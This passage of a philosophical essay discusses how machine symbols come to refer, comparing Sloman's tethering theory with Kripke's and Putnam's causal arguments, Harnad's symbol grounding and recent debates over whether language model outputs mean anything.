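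P2 has a better claim to refer to apples if it uses what people type. If someone told it that a disease had killed every apple tree, it could change its beliefs and drop its plan to recommend a pie. Its use of "apple" would then depend on what happens to apples, as long as people kept it informed. So whether P2 refers to anything depends on how it uses what people tell it, not just on the fact that it has a terminal.

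### What does "Reference without causal links" add?

The title of the 1986 paper, "Reference without causal links", seems to go further than the remark about the Tower of London. But Sloman may well have been working on both papers at once, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind completely between them. The University of Sussex's list of research reports gives the 1986 paper as number 47 and "What enables a machine to understand?", dated 1985, as number 53. The stronger argument below is a reconstruction that starts from the 1985 position, not a summary of the 1986 text.

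Suppose that nothing inside a machine makes its axioms true. If the axioms have a model at all, the model must include something outside the machine. The symbols would then seem to refer to external things, even if the machine had no cameras, arms or terminal.

The axioms for "below" can be adapted to show that a machine's symbols need not be about its own memory. If we add that every box has another box above it, the stack never ends, so no finite collection of objects satisfies the axioms. The machine's memory is finite, so the axioms cannot be about its memory locations. This does not show that the symbols are about anything physical, because the axioms are also true of the counting numbers if "below" means "less than". The argument supports thoughts of the form "there is something such that...", which the 1985 paper already allowed without causal links.

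The title's claim and the Tower of London example are consistent if the reference that needs no links is of this general kind. Sloman's later work fits this reading. In *Getting meaning off the ground*, Sloman (2002) held that a theory's structure can fix meaning to a considerable extent but always leaves it partly indeterminate, and that links to the senses then make it more definite.

### Does history decide what a name refers to?

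According to causal theories of reference, a word refers to a thing because a chain of events connects the word back to that thing. The best-known version comes from *Naming and Necessity*, lectures the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave in 1970. In his account, someone first names a thing, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the end of the chain can refer to the thing while knowing very little about it.

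Kripke also argued that speakers can refer to something even when their beliefs about it are false. Suppose someone's only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but an unknown man named Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the proof. The speaker's belief fits Schmidt, but the name "Gödel" still refers to Gödel.

Sloman had already accepted that names of particular things need a causal link, so he could agree with much of this. But the Gödel example is a problem for the way he combined theory and links. In the example of the boxes, the links determine which of the interpretations that make all the axioms true is the right one. If one axiom is that Gödel proved the theorem, which is false in the Gödel example, then no interpretation in which "Gödel" refers to Gödel makes all the axioms true, so the links cannot make the name refer to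 him.

Sloman could require only that *enough* of the axioms be true, as he did for mental words. This works for people who know a lot about Gödel, but not for someone whose only belief about him is false. Sloman could also add an axiom that Gödel is the person to whom this use of the name traces back. That would pick out the right person, but the chain of uses, rather than the rest of the theory, would then mostly determine whom the name refers to.

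Putnam made a similar argument about general words in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet Putnam held that they were referring to different liquids. This doesn't conflict with what Sloman said about magnetism, since he required a causal link for physical properties too. It does count against the view that a theory could pick out water without a causal link.

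The causal theory has its own difficulties. The lecture notes *The Causal Theory of Reference* give the example of someone naming a dog by pointing at it and saying that this is "Fido". The finger also points at the dog's nose and collar, so the audience has to know that the name is for an animal, which looks like a piece of theory. Future things are harder still for the causal theory to explain. The first child born in the year 2100 cannot have caused anyone to say anything today, but people can talk about that child now. Sloman's approach handles this easily. People have links to the present and a theory of how years follow one another, which let them refer to the child much as the axioms let the machine refer to the blue box.

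Sloman's 2002 view of a system's history raises a further problem. He said that how a system came to exist is irrelevant to what it does now, so a similar system assembled at random would support the same states and processes. Suppose such an accident produces a copy of P2 that has never spoken to anyone. By his 1985 standard, the copy cannot yet think about the Tower of London, although it is internally identical to a machine that can. Sloman can hold both views if he says that the building a machine is thinking about sometimes depends on the machine's history, but what happens inside the machine does not.

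### Putnam's argument from unintended models

Putnam later made a more radical argument, which applies to every word in the language. He argued that even a complete theory of the world, with every sentence in it true, would not settle what the words refer to.

One version of the argument begins by pairing off the objects in the world in any way we like. Suppose a cat named Tibbles is paired with a certain cherry. We reinterpret each name to refer to the partner of the thing it used to refer to, so "Tibbles" now names the cherry, and we reinterpret each descriptive word to apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. "Tibbles is asleep" now means that the cherry is the partner of something asleep, which is true exactly when the cat is asleep. Every other sentence keeps its truth value in the same way, so we can't use the truth or falsity of any sentence to rule out the new interpretation.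 The six ways of stacking the boxes are a small example of the same problem.

The argument is a problem for anyone who relies on axioms alone. According to *The Computer's View of Semantics*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the designer of a knowledge base has an interpretation in mind, but the computer has access only to the propositions. It can work out what follows from them, but the same conclusions follow whether "Tibbles" refers to a cat or a cherry.

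Putnam's method is also a problem for McDermott, who relied on the robot's sensors to rule out the rice-pudding interpretation of (CAR-COMING). The method gives an interpretation that has nothing to do with cars but is true whenever a car is coming, so the sensors would be as reliable as before. If we don't reinterpret the robot's own actions, the new interpretation also passes McDermott's other tests.

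Sloman accepts some indeterminacy in what symbols refer to, but this does not solve the problem. Saying that Newton's "mass" was indeterminate between two closely related quantities is very different from saying that "cat" might just as well refer to cherries. Sloman needs causal links to rule out the second kind of indeterminacy.

Putnam expected this answer and said that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. If we add the sentence "'cat' refers to whatever is causally connected with it in the right way", we can reinterpret the words "causally connected" like any others, so that "cat" can again refer to cherries.

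The American philosopher David Lewis replied in 1984 that this misunderstands the causal theory, which holds that causes themselves settle what words refer to, whatever anyone says about them. The causal theorist is not proposing to add a sentence about causes and make it come out true. This reply suits Sloman, whose account of meaning inside the machine already works that way. The address "40" makes the processor change location 40, and would do so even if the machine had no word for "cause". In the same way, a sensor under a stack of boxes responds to the green box and not to the object paired with it in a philosopher's list.

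Putnam could still ask why this causal relation, out of all the relations between words and things, should count as reference. Sloman can reply that a robot using "lowest" to guide its arm will succeed or fail because of the green box, and can correct its beliefs when the box moves. Nothing comparable connects the arm to the box's partner, which is a good reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation for things near the arm. The causal links to Julius Caesar or the interior of the sun are much longer, so the case for the ordinary interpretation there depends on how well the theory extends reference from nearby things to distant ones.

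## Must symbols be grounded in the senses, and does text alone suffice?

In the late 1980s Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for a difficulty much like Sloman's regress of translations. The problem is how a machine's symbols can have meanings of their own, and not just the meanings that people read into them. In a 1990 paper, Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more Chinese words. A code-breaker might eventually work the language out with the help of a first language and some idea of what people write about. But Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read, and that a machine with only symbols would be in the same position.

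### Building meaning up from the senses

People can tell two horses apart and can also recognise that both are horses. Harnad explained these abilities by two kinds of mental representation, neither of them symbolic. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern that a thing produces on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. Comparing these copies is enough to tell horses apart but not to recognise a horse, because the shapes that horses produce blend into those of mules and donkeys. Recognising a horse requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. Harnad said that some detectors for these features may be inborn but that people learn most of them, and he suggested that neural networks could learn them too.

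The word "horse" is grounded when it names what such a detector picks out. If "stripes" is grounded in the same way, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra can recognise one. This is indirect grounding, and Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built from such combinations.

In *Language Evolution and Direct vs Indirect Symbol Grounding*, a published conversation with ChatGPT, Harnad (2023) insisted that grounding is a capacity to do things, such as telling apples from baseballs and eating only the apples, not an association between words and experiences. He left felt experience out because nobody yet knows what it contributes. He had also admitted in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad 1993) that grounding "does not equal meaning". He claimed that meaning requires grounding, which leaves open what else meaning requires.

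### Did Harnad revive an old mistake?

Concept empiricism is the view that people get all their simple concepts from experiencing examples and define their other concepts in terms of these. Sloman thought it was wrong but tempting, because there seem to be only two ways to learn a concept, from a definition or from examples, and definitions ultimately depend on concepts learned some other way. He thought Harnad had been misled by it, and his slides *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) list symbol grounding as "concept empiricism recently reincarnated".

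Sloman took his main argument from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody can have experiences without already having concepts. For example, to learn the concept of a triangle by looking at triangles, a child must already be able to separate a figure from its background and notice that its edges are straight and enclose a space. These abilities can't all come from looking at things, because looking depends on them. Kant could not say where they came from. Sloman credited evolution, giving the example of deer, which can see well enough to run with the herd soon after birth.

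This argument is less damaging to Harnad than Sloman suggested. Harnad called his approach empiricist, but he allowed for inborn detectors, and a copy of the light falling on the eye does not require any concepts. Kant's argument shows that a learner must start with some machinery for organising what arrives through the senses, but Harnad can accept this and still deny that the machinery already has meanings.

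Words without visible examples are a bigger problem for Harnad. Nobody can point to an instance of "not" or "if", although Sloman mentions a philosopher who thought people might understand "or" from experiences of hesitating. Nobody has seen an electron either. Harnad could say that "electron" is grounded indirectly, by defining it in words for observable things, but philosophers of science had tried to write such definitions and failed. In 1927 the American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept amounts to the operations that measure it. Yet physicists often replace one way of measuring something with a better one and go on talking about the same thing.

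### Tethering symbols to the world

Sloman's alternative, symbol tethering, builds on the 1985 paper's idea of implicit definition. A symbol gets most of its meaning from a theory, and links to the senses then narrow that meaning.

Sloman illustrates this with projective geometry, in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If we swap "point" with "line" and "lie on" with "meet in", each axiom turns into the other, so the axioms don't determine which things are points and which are lines. Connecting "point" to a detector for small dots would settle this, but the detector would add little, because the axioms already determine most of what the words mean.

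Sloman conjectured that something similar explains why people blind from birth can understand so much about colour. People may be born with a general mechanism for thinking about the properties of surfaces, such as texture and warmth. Colour concepts may then need only a few extra settings, which even blind people might be born with. He offered no experiment to support this.

He also complained that Harnad left out what a system does with its symbols. An operating system uses symbols to schedule programs and control who may open a file. Sloman held that these symbols get part of their meaning from this use, which doesn't involve the senses.

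### How much do Harnad and Sloman still disagree about?

Harnad's best answer is that a web of symbols with no ties to anything outside it can be interpreted in any way that fits its structure. He argued that what a person's thoughts mean does not depend on how somebody else could interpret them, so their meaning must come from something other than a good fit. Sloman had accepted much of this in 1985, when he said that a thinker with no causal links could not think about the Tower of London in particular. Harnad required only that some words have detectors and that the rest depend on those words.

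Sloman and Harnad disagree less about theoretical terms like "electron" than they seem to. Harnad allowed grounded words to combine into definitions like "horse with stripes", and also into whole statements about more abstract things. If a set of such statements can ground a new word without defining it, then "electron" can get its meaning from a theory that also mentions sparks and magnets, which is hardly different from what Sloman calls tethering.

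Suppose engineers give a machine its theory first and a camera the next day. Sloman and Harnad could agree about what its symbols mean once it has the camera, but they would disagree about whether the symbols meant anything before then. Sloman would say that they already had rather indefinite meanings, which the camera made more definite. Harnad would say that they were only shapes until the camera arrived. The disagreement would affect how the engineers work, since Harnad would want them to build the detectors first.

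### Shadows and unicorns

Christiansen and Chater (1993) made a different criticism of Harnad in *Symbol Grounding*, at the conference where he presented his 1993 paper. They argued that grounding was a new name for the old problem of how words refer, and had the same difficulties. Harnad had told them that his problem was separate and empirical. They replied that nobody can investigate what a symbol in some organism refers to without a theory of reference.

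If a detector means whatever sets it off, it can never be wrong. When someone walking at night mistakes a pattern of shadows for a person, their detector would mean "person or pattern of shadows", and they would have made no mistake. Counting only what set it off while the walker was learning the concept doesn't solve the problem, because any finite set of examples fits many concepts, and we can find out which one the walker learned only from later cases, including the shadows. Counting only what sets it off in good conditions, such as daylight, doesn't solve it either. Night is good for detecting people-or-shadows, so we would have to know what the detector means before we could say which conditions are good.

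The other difficulty Christiansen and Chater raise concerns things that do not exist. Harnad's example was a unicorn that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it, so nobody could train a detector on one. He said that people understand the phrase by combining words like "horse", "horn" and "vanish". Christiansen and Chater replied that every word for something non-existent would then need a definition. If a word had no definition, we could conclude that the thing it names exists, which is absurd. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that all words have definitions, but psychologists had found that ordinary concepts generally do not.

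They did not discuss Sloman, but his theory deals better with a word like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The word got its meaning from a theory of burning that turned out to be false. Theory also helps with the shadows. A walker who believes that people usually answer when spoken to can call out, hear nothing and conclude that nobody is there. The meaning of "person" then depends on more than what sets off one detector. Harnad can say something similar about apples, since someone who mistakes a baseball for an apple will discover the error by biting it. These replies reduce the problem of error but do not remove it, because a finite number of beliefs and physical tests also fits more than one concept.

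### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

A language model learns by predicting which piece of text comes next in a passage and adjusting itself when it is wrong. A model that has learned only in this way is a lot like P2, Sloman's machine with only a terminal, and even more like Harnad's learner with all of Chinese literature. Sloman seems not to have published any comment on language models, so we have to infer what his theory implies about them.

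In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful reply. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story no longer shows a limit on what such a system can write, but the question remains whether the system means anything by what it writes.

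Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answered in 2024 with the causal theory of reference. In their example, which resembles Kripke's about Gödel, Luke has heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke still refers to Peano when he repeats it. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a language model may be more like Luke than like the ants, because its words also come from people who used them to refer.

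Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, replied that this covers only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to, or where "here" is when a model writes it. They also held that people, not words, refer to things, so neither a model nor its words can refer to anything. They still wanted to judge a model's statements as true or false, so they proposed that a model's summary of research on electrons can be *about* electrons, as it would be if a person had written it, although the model cannot refer to them.

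Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argued that even in the favourable cases, the history of a word's use cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. Wherever people have used "water" for water, oxygen has been present too, since water contains it, yet the word refers to water and not to oxygen. Ostertag also pointed out that Kripke required more than history, because people who pick up a name must also intend to use it as the previous speaker did.

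Sloman's theory suggests a way, which Ostertag did not consider, to fill the gap. People say that water is wet, that fish swim in it and that it contains oxygen, and they do not say these things about oxygen. A model learns many such connections from text. The history of the words would then link them to the world, and the connections would serve as a theory that selects what the words are linked to. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill had argued in 2022 that a model can acquire meaning from relations of this kind. Their view is closer to Sloman's than anyone else's in the dispute, although their argument does not come from him.

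### Could the words be meaningless all the same?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argued that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she said depends on whether she meant the animal or the sports equipment. The intention need not be conscious, but they argued that a language model cannot have even an unconscious one. It breaks text into pieces that often do not match words, learns only which pieces tend to follow which, and represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

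The last point is true only of the first step inside a model. Later steps combine the numbers for each piece of text with those for the pieces around it, so "bat" gets different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The model's own processing can therefore distinguish the two senses, though this does not show that the model intends anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also criticised Piantadosi and Hill, and their criticism would apply to Sloman. A model might use "and" exactly as logic requires, but an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning "and". The pattern therefore gives the word its meaning only if the sentences it joins already mean something. Sloman had found the same problem when he showed that a computer's 1 and 0 could swap meanings. He thought that what a system does with its beliefs, and ultimately what it wants, would solve it. On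 this view, the case that a model means something by its words is weak if it only predicts text and stronger if it acts on what it has written.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most challenging example is an imaginary language that has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it would get exactly the same text as a model trained on English, and the two would end up identical. Hattiangadi and Schoubye concluded that models are not sensitive to meaning. Sloman could accept the example, because he never thought that what happens inside a machine settles which particular things it refers to. The two models would still be linked to different things through the different writers of their training text.

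A printed book also has links of this kind. The name "Peano" in a history of mathematics refers to Peano, but the book understands nothing, and its words have only derivative meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore be right about a model's words without having shown that the model understands them. To judge whether it does, Sloman would look at what the model does with the words. Within a conversation, a language model, unlike a book, can draw a conclusion from two of its own sentences and change its account when a reader corrects it, though not always reliably.

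### Models with images and tools

Many current models take images as well as text, and they act through tools, for example by searching the web or running programs. In 1993 Christiansen and Chater objected that neural networks usually worked on data that programmers had prepared, so anyone could reinterpret it as being about something else. Networks now learn from ordinary photographs, which makes them better candidates for Harnad's feature detectors.

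Tools matter more to Sloman's account. Suppose a model edits a file, runs the program in it, reads the error message and edits the file again. The file's name leads the model to that file and no other, much as the address "40" led a simple computer to location 40. By Sloman's standard for internal reference, the model has a strong claim to refer to the file, and it can check whether its beliefs about the file are true. A web search gives it a less direct link to the outside world. If a disease killed every apple tree, the model could read about it, while P2 would have to wait for somebody to type in the news.

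Harnad asks for more than this. He wants a robot that can recognise, name and act appropriately on whatever its content words refer to. A model that correctly labels a photograph of an apple has recognised and named it, but cannot pick the apple up. For Sloman, being able to pick it up would be one more link, which would help make the meaning of "apple" more definite but isn't needed for the word to have meaning.
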